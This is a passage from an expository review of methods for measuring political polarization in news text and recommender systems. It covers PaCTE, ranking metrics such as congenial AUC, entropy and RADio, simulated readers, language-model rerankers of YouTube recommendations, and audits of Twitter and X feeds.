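The score is 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, so the score runs from 0 to 1. For example, the liberal outlet's vector might be (1, 0) and the conservative outlet's (0.6, 0.8), though real vectors have hundreds of numbers. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. If the conservative outlet's vector is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the similarity is −0.6 and the score is 0.8.

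He and colleagues tested this method on 66,368 articles about COVID-19 from three liberal and three conservative US outlets, which form nine liberal-conservative pairs. They measured how many of the most polarized topics on a reference list appeared in the method's top three. Picking three topics at random would find 30% of them.

| Method | Average share of the most polarized topics found |
|---|---|
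| PaCTE | 0.52 |
| Random picking | 0.30 |
| Leave-out estimator | 0.26 |
| PaCTE with shuffled partisan labels | 0.26 |
| PaCTE without fine-tuning | 0.11 |

The last figure is the average of the values in the researchers' results table, although their text gives 0.04. PaCTE clearly beats the alternatives, but it still misses almost half the topics it should find. The nine pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each outlet appears in three of them, so one unusual outlet could shift a third of the results.

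The leave-out estimator's poor results also call for some caution, because the method relies on comparing many speakers within each party to cancel out any one person's habits. A comparison of two outlets has only one newsroom on each side, so a stock phrase that every reporter in a newsroom uses will look partisan.

### Whether the training creates the difference

A model trained to separate two groups of articles tends to place them far apart whatever they contain. In PaCTE's results, every topic scored below 0.1 without fine-tuning. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model and compared vectors for whole documents instead of topics, every score was above 0.98, which corresponds to a cosine similarity below −0.96. It is hard to believe that liberal and conservative outlets were almost perfectly opposed on every aspect of the pandemic, and the high scores instead reflect the classifier's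 training to tell the two groups apart.

The size of a PaCTE score therefore has little meaning by itself. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a topic is 40% polarized, and scores from two separately trained models are not comparable. The order of the topics within one model may still be meaningful, and the shuffled labels provide useful evidence for this. A model trained on shuffled labels also learns to separate two groups, but it did no better than chance at finding the polarized topics, so the true labels must have contributed something.

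What the model detects could still be house style, which the older leaning classifiers also picked up. If an outlet's pandemic business coverage has a standard opening line and its mask coverage does not, business may look more polarized than masks. A tougher control would be to train the model to separate two groups that each contain liberal and conservative outlets. The model could then learn house styles but little about party, so any topics that still scored high would be suspect.

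A more basic problem is that He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same topical articles they then scored. A model can memorise accidental features of its training articles, much as a rarely mentioned creek looked like a partisan signal in the naive count of congressional speech. Gentzkow and colleagues spent much of their paper removing this kind of error. To fix it, PaCTE could be trained on some of the articles and used to score the others, rotating until every article has been scored. This would take only some extra computing time.

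Averages of only ten articles are noisy, and noise tends to make two groups look different even when they aren't. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) describes this problem for the Wasserstein distance, another measure of distance between groups, which comes out too large when samples are small and the data have many dimensions. It recommends shuffling the group labels many times, recording the distances that appear by chance, and comparing the real distance with them. PaCTE uses a different formula, but there is good reason to apply the same check, since it averages only ten articles in a space of several hundred dimensions.

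Other methods try to separate partisan differences from subject matter. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) sorts social media posts into clusters and looks for pairs, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, whose average vectors are very similar. The two clusters in a pair are presumably about the same subject, so the remaining difference should be mostly political. The four most similar pairs define a left-right direction, and each post's score is its position along it. This handles subject matter better than training on outlets does, but it relies heavily on the assumption that paired clusters share a subject, and the clusters still get their leaning from ratings of the news sites that their posts cite.

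The most convincing test would compare text distances with something outside the text. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models for modelling human beliefs* (2024) measures the distance between users for and against each of 48 political issues. The distance was largest for gay marriage and also high for abortion and euthanasia, while free trade and term limits were among the less divided issues. The study then compares these distances with the gap in support for each issue between Republican and Democratic users, based on what the users reported about themselves. PaCTE has not been checked against people's stated views in this way.

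### Three measures of a ranked list

A news ranker decides which articles people see first, but it has little control over how far apart outlets are politically in what they write. Researchers have several ways to score its rankings. All of them rely on labels of political leaning, so errors in the labels carry over into the scores.

*Congenial AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen congenial item ranks above a randomly chosen uncongenial one. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for YouTube recommendations. For example, a list of three congenial items (C) and two uncongenial ones (N) in the order C C N C N has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a C and an N. The first two Cs are each above both Ns, and the third is above only the last N, so the C ranks higher in 5 of the 6 pairs and congenial AUC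 is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that neither kind of item tends to rank higher, and a value below 0.5 means that uncongenial items do.

*Entropy* measures how evenly the items at the top are spread over the possible leanings, whatever the user's own politics:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each p is the share of the list with one leaning. Ghasemian and colleagues sort the top ten videos into five groups from very left to very right. Entropy is 0 if all ten fall into one group and reaches its maximum of 2.32 if each group has two videos. On sessions with a right-leaning viewing history, YouTube's own order had an entropy of 1.51 and a congenial AUC of 0.50. Rerankers designed only to match the user's history lowered the entropy to about 1.3 and raised the congenial AUC to between 0.59 and 0.71.

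The third measure, RADio, compares the list with a reference that the designer chooses. The version in *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) gives items less weight the further down they are, because fewer people look at them. The first item has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. In C C N C N, the congenial items have a combined weight of 1.75 (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) out of 2.28, so they make up 77% of what the user is likely to notice, although they are only 60% of the list.

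RADio then measures the divergence between this weighted mix, Q, and the reference mix, P. It uses the square root of a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which one can write with the entropy formula above:

D = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) ), where M is the average of P and Q

D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The table applies all three measures to the same five items in different orders. The reference for RADio is the pool of available items, which is 60% congenial.

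| Order | Congenial AUC | Entropy | RADio divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C N C N | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| C N C N C | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| N N C C C | 0 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Entropy doesn't change when the items it covers are reordered. RADio is sensitive to order but doesn't measure which side the order favours, so a list that favours the user's side and a list that favours the other side both score higher than the mixed list. Only congenial AUC distinguishes them, but it compares items in pairs without regard to position, so swapping the first two items counts as much as swapping two neighbours at the bottom, which hardly anyone reaches.

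Entropy and RADio also both treat political leanings as separate categories, ignoring how far apart they are. A top ten split evenly between "right" and "very right" has the same entropy as one split evenly between "very left" and "very right", though the second is far more politically varied. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in RADio, which treats two left-wing parties as being as different from each other as either is from the far right.

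RADio can compare a recommendation list with almost any reference, and the choice of reference determines what the score means. RADio defines five metrics. *Calibration* compares the list with the user's reading history, and *Fragmentation* compares it with other users' lists. The other three compare it with the pool of available articles. *Representation* covers political viewpoints, *Activation* covers emotional tone, and *Alternative Voices* covers people from minority groups.

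What counts as a good score on these measures depends on the publisher's aims. In a longer journal version, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) link the choice of target score to ideas about democracy. A publisher that wants balanced debate would give every viewpoint equal space. One that wants readers to know the state of public opinion would give each viewpoint space in proportion to how common it is, and one that wants to challenge the powerful would give the most space to the rarest viewpoints. If 90% of the available articles favour one party, a Representation score of 0 against that pool means that the ranker has reproduced the imbalance.

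RADio is now used regularly, with variations. *D-RDW* (2025) applies it to news recommenders and measures Representation by political party. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) turns off the rank weights because it studies which articles become candidates, before they are ranked.

The scores in the original test of RADio are easy to misread. Vrijenhoek and colleagues ran six rankers on data from MSN News and compared each list's mentions of political actors with those in the pool. Four trained news recommenders had Representation scores between 0.12 and 0.14, while random ordering, which can't favour any party, scored 0.26. Over many lists, the mix from random ordering matches the pool, but any single short list will differ from it by chance, and RADio calculates the divergence for each list before averaging. A high score therefore has to be compared with the score that chance alone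 would produce before anyone concludes that a ranker is skewed.

### A more varied feed that is also more hostile

Suppose a conservative reader's feed shows eight posts from the right and two from the left, with the left-wing posts in fourth and eighth place. One of the ten is an insult. To make the mix fairer, the platform introduces a ranker that draws on a pool that is half left and half right and alternates between the sides, starting with the right. The ranker fills the three extra places for the left with the left-wing posts that have the highest predicted engagement, and all three call Republican voters traitors. They replace three plain explainers on tax and energy.

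| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from the right / from the left | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| RADio divergence from the pool | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Hostile posts | 1 | 4 |

Congenial AUC rises only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60, because it depends on the order of the posts rather than on how many come from each side. Entropy and RADio both improve clearly, but the reader now sees four times as many insults. The example is invented, but it is plausible for a ranker that chooses opposing posts by engagement.

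RADio's other metrics wouldn't reliably catch the problem. In the MSN test, Representation counted which politicians and parties an article mentioned, so a post that abuses Republicans adds to the representation of Republicans. Activation uses the strength of an article's sentiment but ignores whether it is positive or negative, so a joyful report of a rescue can score the same as a tirade. It also measures only the distance from the pool. A list gets a high score whether it is much calmer or much angrier than the pool.

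Designers who care about hostility have to measure it separately. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) scores news articles separately on partisan wording, the stance a knowledgeable reader would attribute to the whole article, and the intensity of us-versus-them emotion. Ghasemian and colleagues track conspiratorial and extreme videos as well as leaning. When they told language models to demote such videos and broaden the range of views, the videos moved down the list, but entropy stayed close to YouTube's level. Measuring entropy alone would have missed the instruction's effect.

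Even a good hostility score measures only the posts, not their effect on readers. Two conservatives may see the same four insults, and one may scroll past while the other comes away disliking Democrats more than before, yet their feeds would have identical scores. To measure the effect, researchers have to ask people, for instance with feeling thermometers before and after a change in the feed.

The text measures are just as indirect a guide to attitudes. In Congress, the gap between the parties' votes shrank from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and has grown since, while the gap in their language stayed small until the 1990s. If the words and votes of the same politicians can follow such different trends, the wording of news articles is a poor guide to what millions of readers believe. Lists of recommendations can be even more indirect. Ghasemian and colleagues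 reordered YouTube suggestions that an earlier study had collected by having automated accounts replay real people's viewing histories, so no viewer ever saw the reordered lists.

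## Simulations and offline tests of rankers

Researchers often test a ranker without deploying it to real users. They either simulate readers with a program or take records of what real people watched and see how another ranker would have ordered the same items. Both methods need fewer resources than a live trial. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a trial with a browser extension needs developers, infrastructure and people who agree to install it, and platforms increasingly restrict outside access.

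A simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) points out that what people read on a live platform depends on their own choices, the accounts they follow and the ranker, which are hard to vary independently. In a simulation, the programmer sets every user's true preferences and can measure how far a ranker strays from them. But the simulated users behave as the programmer assumed they would. Recorded histories contain real behaviour, but people were responding to the old ranker, so the histories don't show what the same people would have done with a new list.

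### Simulated readers with mixed views

Earlier simulations typically gave each user one position on a left-right scale. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021), in *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, allowed for people who lean left on one issue and right on another. They collected more than 900,000 articles, gave each a source label, and sampled 40,000 on 14 topics, split equally among five political leanings. They based their simulated users on nine political types from Pew Research Center surveys. Each user had a score from 0 to 1 for every combination of topic and leaning. One "devout and diverse" user, for instance, scored very liberal articles at 0.86 on welfare but only 0.045 on immigration.

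The rankers had no access to these scores and learned from likes and dislikes instead. They gave users with extreme views narrower lists, and those users liked more of what they got, so optimizing a ranker for engagement would be unlikely to broaden the lists. The rankers also pushed users with mixed views towards one side. One ranker learned from the words in articles, and terms like "baby" are common in conservative articles on both abortion and health care. As a result, it recommended conservative articles on health care to "devout and diverse" users who had liked conservative articles on abortion, although they preferred liberal ones on health care. Another ranker, which recommended what similar users had liked, grouped them with more consistently right-leaning types. An ideal ranker with access to everyone's preferences made neither error.

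These users each saw 1,000 recommendations, and their preferences never changed. Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, used the same collection of 40,000 articles to track how reading changes over repeated visits. They simulated 500 users making 40,000 visits in total and retrained the ranker on the accumulated clicks after every 200 visits. Even with fixed preferences, every group except the "bystanders", four of the five, read increasingly extreme articles. In this model, retraining a ranker on clicks on its own recommendations was therefore enough to make users' reading more one-sided.

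In a second version, each article a user read raised that user's preference for similar articles by 0.03, and the users' views became more extreme too. This result follows largely from the rule, because reading ten very liberal articles about guns adds 0.3 to a preference on a scale that initially runs from 0 to 1, and nothing in the simulation lowers a preference. Zhang and colleagues also tried reordering each list to match the user's original mix of leanings, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

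*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) calls this kind of loop the main method for studying long-term feedback when online experiments are infeasible. Newer versions replace the fixed rules with language models. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues assign a model an opinion and a level of stubbornness, show it a post, and ask for its updated opinion. This means tone can affect the result, whereas older numerical models treat a polite post and an aggressive one as identical if they take the same stance. Recommending new contacts or extra posts generally made the simulated users' opinions more spread out and more extreme, by up to 0.12 on measures with a maximum of 1. However, the simulated users had no memory of earlier posts, and the study measured opinions on an issue, not dislike of the other side.

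Echo chambers may also form without a sophisticated ranker. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), language-model agents on a minimal platform could only post, repost and follow, but they still formed echo chambers by following agents like themselves. It is hard to know how far to trust this result, because the agents may be reproducing the many discussions of online echo chambers in their training text.

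### Words that carry politics from one topic to another

Some of the researchers behind the Pew-type simulations later tried to fix the problem of misleading words. In *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation*, Shivaram, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated users who preferred liberal articles on one topic and conservative articles on another. About 90% of the training articles came from the first topic, as might happen when a new issue enters the news. A ranker that has learned to promote articles containing "far right" because a user likes liberal coverage of guns will also promote liberal coverage of the new issue, even though the user prefers conservative coverage of it.

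Their ranker uses *attention*, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the ranker's representation of an article. They changed its training in two ways. First, they found the 200 terms that best predicted political leaning across the whole collection, including "socialist", "radical" and the names of prominent politicians, and penalised the ranker when its representation of an article resembled them. Second, they also trained it to guess whether a given word came from the article's headline, which rewards attention to words about the article's subject. In a test on gun control and climate change, the penalty moved attention from words like "trump" and "democrats" towards "fossil" and "environmental".

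The table gives average accuracy in predicting what users liked, over 45 pairs of topics.

| Ranker | Familiar topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 68.2% | 49.8% |
| Attention with both changes | 68.7% | 55.2% |
| Separate rankers, told each article's topic | 70.1% | 59.6% |

The separate rankers learned from the same few articles on the new topic, so the gap between 49.8% and 59.6% comes from the familiar topic's influence. The two changes closed a little over half of that gap. But the improved ranker was still wrong almost half the time on the new topic. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the articles on each topic were split evenly between liberal and conservative.

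Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. The users' likes depended on the outlet's leaning, and a ranker can recognise an outlet by its house style. If a user likes *Breitbart* on guns and dislikes it on climate, the style is a misleading clue, and neither change was designed to remove it. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't need anyone's political profile. It uses knowledge of partisan language only during training, to make the ranker rely on that language less.

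### Recommending what political opposites read

A ranker that ignores partisan words may still produce a one-sided feed. If mostly right-leaning outlets cover a topic, a ranker that cannot detect leaning may recommend only their articles, however neutral the wording. *Constructing Political Coordinates* makes this argument and instead models each reader's leanings, using them to find articles from the other side.

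Its system first splits each article's representation in two. Training makes one half useful for predicting whether the article is left, centre or right, and the other half useless for that. The system keeps the political half, which earlier methods discarded, and describes a user by the average political half of the articles they have read, with more weight on those they liked. It then measures how far the user is from nine "landmark" users, one for each Pew type. These nine distances are the user's *Constructed Political Coordinates*.

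To choose articles, the system finds the eight users whose pattern of distances is most unlike the reader's, then draws on what they and their nearest neighbours liked. The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated users, with ten recommendations each, against a standard ranker that draws on the most similar users. The new system's recommendations differed from a user's earlier reading on the same topic by an average of 1.64 points on a five-point scale of leaning, compared with 1.00 for the standard ranker. Entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.70. The share of recommendations that users would click on fell from 64% to 41%. The researchers intended this drop because they wanted to recommend articles that users would not normally choose.

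Those gains look less impressive when compared with random selection, which the researchers did not include. The articles were spread evenly over the five positions, so two drawn at random would differ by 1.6 points on average. Each user had read only 20 articles across 14 topics, so many of the comparisons must rest on one or two articles. Random picks would probably have produced a shift of about the same size. Ten random picks would also have had an average entropy of about 0.85, higher than the system's 0.70.

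The coordinates worked better than a cruder way of finding opposites. When the researchers instead chose each user's opposites by comparing article ratings, core conservatives received 107 articles on technology, all from very liberal outlets. With the coordinates they received 46, which averaged about one point left of centre. The second list is probably more useful to a reader who wants to understand the other side. However, the test favours the method because the landmarks were averages of the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform has.

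Like the λ in the earlier formula, the coordinates could also be used for the opposite purpose. The researchers note that they could have recommended from a user's nearest political neighbours to maximize clicks, but consider such a system unethical.

### A mixed audience as a sign of reliability

A ranker can also use people's politics without trying to balance anyone's feed. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, proposed promoting sites that attract visitors from across the political range, on the theory that such sites have higher journalistic standards. They used browsing records from 6,890 Americans who had rated their own partisanship from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). They measured reliability with 0-to-100 scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on criteria such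 as accountability and financial transparency.

They measured diversity as the variance of the visitors' positions. If a site has five visitors at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, their average is 4 and the variance is (9 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 9) / 5 = 5.2. The variance is 0 if all five visitors are at 7, but also if all five are at 4, so a site scores high for having a mixed audience, not a moderate one.

The number of visitors a site had was almost unrelated to its reliability (a correlation of 0.03). Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability after the researchers controlled for the average visitor's politics, or 0.22 when they gave frequent visitors more weight. This is a moderate relationship with many exceptions. It was almost five times as strong among sites whose average visitor was a Republican as among sites whose average visitor was a Democrat. For sites with a Democratic average visitor,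 it nearly vanished when frequent visitors counted for more.

Bhadani and colleagues added diversity to a standard ranker that recommends sites popular with similar users. On its own, the standard ranker tended to recommend less reliable sites than the ones people had visited. With diversity added, its recommendations were more reliable than people's own choices, and the improvement was largest for people with the most slanted reading and for those who visited the least reliable sites. Overall, the modified ranker was no more likely to drop reliable right-leaning sites than reliable left-leaning ones.

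Predictions of what people would visit became slightly less accurate. The loss was statistically significant only for short lists, but those matter because most people look only at the first few items. The records also show visits, not approval, so partisans who visit a site to get angry at it raise its audience diversity as much as readers who trust it. Someone with enough fake accounts could also manipulate the signal by giving a site a mixed audience. The researchers think platforms could defend against this with the tools they already use to detect fake accounts.

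### Language models as YouTube rerankers

All these rankers learn from clicks or visits. A language model can instead follow a written instruction, which makes it easy to change a ranker's goal. Ghasemian and colleagues tested this on the YouTube viewing histories of 128 US adults, which Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Automated accounts later replayed the histories and saved up to 30 videos that YouTube recommended beside each video.

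The researchers cut these histories into sessions of ten consecutive videos, plus the video the person watched next. They kept a session only if at least five of the ten videos, and at least five of the recommended ones, were about politics or society. This left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Neighbouring sessions can share nine of their ten videos, so they provide much less information than the same number of separate sessions would. The researchers widened their error margins to account for this.

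Three models reordered the recommendations: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights anyone can download. They used short summaries of the videos. A plain prompt, which did not mention politics, instructed them to rank the candidates by how well they fitted the user's recent history. A constrained prompt added instructions to include a range of legitimate viewpoints where possible and not to promote conspiratorial or extremist videos or misinformation. For comparison, the researchers ranked the videos by the similarity of their embeddings to the history, without any instructions.

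The table covers 76 people's 5,965 sessions with a right-leaning history. Every figure except entropy is an AUC, the probability that a video of the stated kind ranks above a video not of that kind.

| Ranker | Closest to next video watched | Same topic | Congenial | Conspiratorial or extreme | Entropy of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
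| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.8, plain | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini, constrained | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, constrained | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.8, constrained | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

With the plain prompt, all three models made the lists more relevant and more one-sided. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up. Weighted by rank, such videos made up 20% of YouTube's top five and 35% of these two models' top five. Simple embedding similarity promoted such videos even more, so the effect is not specific to language models. If someone has been watching conspiracy videos, a ranker that looks for similar videos will find more of them.

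Sol's plain ranking was as one-sided as the others', but it was the only model that did not significantly promote conspiratorial or extreme videos. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's safeguards were responsible, although they cannot observe this. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.8 is also a current model and behaved like the much older GPT-4o-mini. A company that changes the model that ranks its feed could therefore change how much extreme material people see, even if the prompt stays the same.

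With every model, the constrained prompt ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos lower than YouTube did and cut their weighted share of the top five to between 10% and 15%. It did not significantly raise diversity above that of YouTube's ranking. The differences in entropy were +0.04, +0.05 and −0.05, all within the margin of error. The lists were more varied than those from the plain prompt, but only enough to offset the narrowing that personalization had caused.

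One reason may be that a reranker can only reorder the videos it receives. If YouTube supplies few left-leaning candidates, no prompt can fill half of the top ten with them. The instruction to demote conspiratorial and extreme videos may also have contributed to the fall in congenial ranking. Almost all such videos in the data leaned right, so demoting them pushes some congenial videos down for these viewers. Sol, which demoted such videos most, also had the lowest congenial score. The researchers did not test the two instructions separately, so it is unclear whether the request for varied viewpoints had any effect by itself.

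The constraint removed most of the relevance that the plain prompt had gained. Ghasemian and colleagues emphasise that the constrained lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's, but that depends on the measure. Their comparison scores rankers on finding the video most similar to the next one watched. YouTube's ranker isn't built to do this, so its score of 0.50 is weak evidence of its quality. In the 106 sessions where the candidates included the video the person actually watched next, YouTube scored 0.70, the plain prompt 0.72 and the constrained prompt 0.59. Those sessions came from only 18 people and are biased towards YouTube, whose recommendations may have led to the choice. Still, given these scores, users might like the constrained feed less than the one they have.

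The results mainly concern right-leaning viewers. About 61% of sessions leaned right and 17% left, and the very left-leaning ones came from nine people. The data contained too few left-wing conspiracy videos to test whether the constrained prompt would work as well on them.

The labels are also open to dispute. Two research assistants who judged 300 videos agreed only moderately on which were conspiratorial or extreme (kappa 0.44). GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the full set, flagged 88% of the videos that people ultimately judged problematic, but people had cleared 38% of the videos it flagged. Some of the demoted videos may therefore have been merely very partisan. The model's instructions made this more likely by including "extreme polarization" in the definition of "extremist". Conservatives could reasonably object if a platform's safety rule lowered the rank of ordinary conservative opinion.

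Nobody watched the reordered lists. In a live feed, a new order would change what people watched, which would change the candidates YouTube offered next, but the test stops after one step of this loop. The researchers also did not measure attitudes. The study is strongest in showing how much one paragraph of instructions can change a ranking, since every ranker sorted the same candidates for the same histories.

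### Whether the models follow topic or party

The plain prompt contains no reference to politics, yet it produced lists that matched the viewer's political side. This could be a by-product of matching topics, because people who watch conservative videos about immigration are mostly recommended other conservative videos about immigration. Ghasemian and colleagues used artificial viewing histories to separate the effect of topic from that of political side.

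In the first experiment, a viewing history might contain only strongly conservative videos about immigration. The candidates were strongly liberal videos about immigration and conservative videos about abortion or elections. A ranker that ranks by similarity of topic puts the liberal immigration videos first, while one that ranks by similarity of party puts them last.

For viewing histories about abortion and immigration, the models favoured topic over political side. The probability that an opposing-side video on the same topic ranked above another video was between 0.71 and 1.00. For elections it fell to between 0.33 and 0.63, and in most cases the models favoured videos from the viewer's own side. The researchers attribute this to election coverage overlapping with the economy, abortion and immigration, which makes topic a weaker guide. Embedding similarity favoured topic throughout. An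 abortion history had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with an opposing-side video about abortion and 0.33 with a same-side video about something else.

This experiment deliberately left out the videos a real viewer would be most likely to get, those on the same topic and from the same side, so its results alone are not good evidence that personalization exposes people to opposing arguments on the issues they care about. A second experiment included those videos, using candidates on one topic from across the political range, and every ranker favoured the viewer's side. For strongly conservative histories about immigration, the models ranked strongly conservative videos above the rest with a probability of 0.80 to 0.89. The pattern was similar for strongly liberal histories.

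Some viewers got videos more extreme than their history. When the history was moderately conservative and about immigration or elections, the models ranked strongly conservative videos above moderately conservative ones. When it was about abortion, they ranked the moderately conservative videos higher. The models also differed in how strongly they sorted videos by political leaning. With strongly conservative histories about abortion, Qwen3.8's first recommendation averaged about 70 on the scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), and its twentieth about 30. GPT-4o-mini's averages were 58 and 46.

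The researchers also wrote a prompt that explicitly told the models to match the user's party. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 complied. GPT-4o-mini put party ahead of topic for immigration but still put topic first for abortion. Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. Its refusal gives limited protection, because the plain prompt had already led Sol to favour the viewer's side without mentioning party. A developer who wanted a partisan feed could get much of the same effect by asking for videos that suit the user.

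## Observations of live platforms

Researchers *audit* a live platform by studying what it shows people. That depends on whom people follow as well as on the ranker, so researchers have to estimate what the same person would have seen without the ranker. Audits differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

### Comparing a feed with what it could have been

Studies most often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Twitter kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts, chosen at random, on a feed without personalization. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, compared that group with users of the ranked feed. It counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it was visible for at least half a second.

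The study measured *amplification*, the extra visibility a ranker gives an item compared with a baseline. An amplification of 100% means a party's tweets reached twice as many users in the ranked feed as in the control group (The Conversation, *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*). In six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, the ranker amplified mainstream-right politicians more than mainstream-left ones. It also favoured right-leaning news sources in the United States.

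Random assignment makes this good evidence about Twitter at that time, but it doesn't show what caused the amplification. If right-wing politicians drew more replies, a ranker with no information about party would have amplified them anyway.

Outside researchers can't assign millions of accounts to a different feed, so they ask volunteers to donate theirs. A volunteer installs a browser extension that records which posts appear on the screen. Paul Bouchaud and colleagues did this for *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023) and calculated amplification for any group of accounts that a volunteer follows:

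amplification = (posts shown from the group / (posts published by the group × s) − 1) × 100%

Here s is the share of all followed accounts' posts that appeared on the volunteer's screen. Suppose those accounts publish 1,000 posts and 100 appear, so s is 0.1. If right-leaning accounts wrote 200 of the 1,000, a neutral selection would show 20 of them. If the volunteer sees 30, amplification is 30/20 − 1, or 50%.

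A chronological baseline favours accounts that post often. It also includes some of the ranker's past influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranker has already shown them. Comparing a ranked feed with this baseline therefore does not measure that influence.

Studies that use automated accounts, or bots, need no volunteers and can repeat the same behaviour exactly, but bots do only what they are programmed to do. Researchers can occasionally use a platform's published code instead. Alex Moehring studied Reddit's politics community using an abrupt jump in the site's ranking formula. Posts just above and just below such a jump should be almost alike, so any difference in their engagement is probably due to their rank.

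### What Twitter's users wanted to see

The 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues also asked users which tweets they wanted to see. Users were asked about the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, mixed in random order. The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, based on how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

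| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
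| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked feed had its biggest effect on anger and a much smaller one on how readers felt about their opponents. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. GPT-4's labels for partisanship, hostility and emotion in the same tweets gave broadly similar results, so the readers' own politics are less likely to have produced the pattern.

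The feed that the researchers assembled from users' stated preferences was less hostile overall, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A conservative would have seen fewer insults to Republicans but about as many to Democrats, which is a drawback for anyone worried about affective polarization. The researchers largely fixed this with a small change. When users rated several tweets equally, they broke the tie in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random. The resulting feed contained much less hostility without showing readers more from their own side.

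That fix was limited to about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranker, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. More importantly, they reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. A tweet can briefly make someone think worse of Republicans without changing the rating they would give on a feeling thermometer three months later.

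### Posts that clash with their readers' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) measured whether the posts that X promoted expressed the values its users hold. The news site 404 Media covered the study in August 2026 and reported that X promotes "ragebait", and more of it to Democrats, but the study didn't measure anger.

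Researchers recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A browser extension saved their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model identified the values expressed in each post. For each value, the researchers estimated whether posts expressing it were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than other posts from accounts the person followed. The comparison excluded posts from accounts the person didn't follow, although X recommends many of them.

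X tended to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It tended to demote posts about caring, dependability, concern for people far away and protecting nature.

The researchers then ranked the 19 values by how much a person cared about each and by how strongly X promoted it, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. People's values had a correlation of 0.302 with those in posts from accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties. The correlation between people's values and those X promoted was −0.150. The table gives the results by party.

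| Users' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X promoted, replication study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
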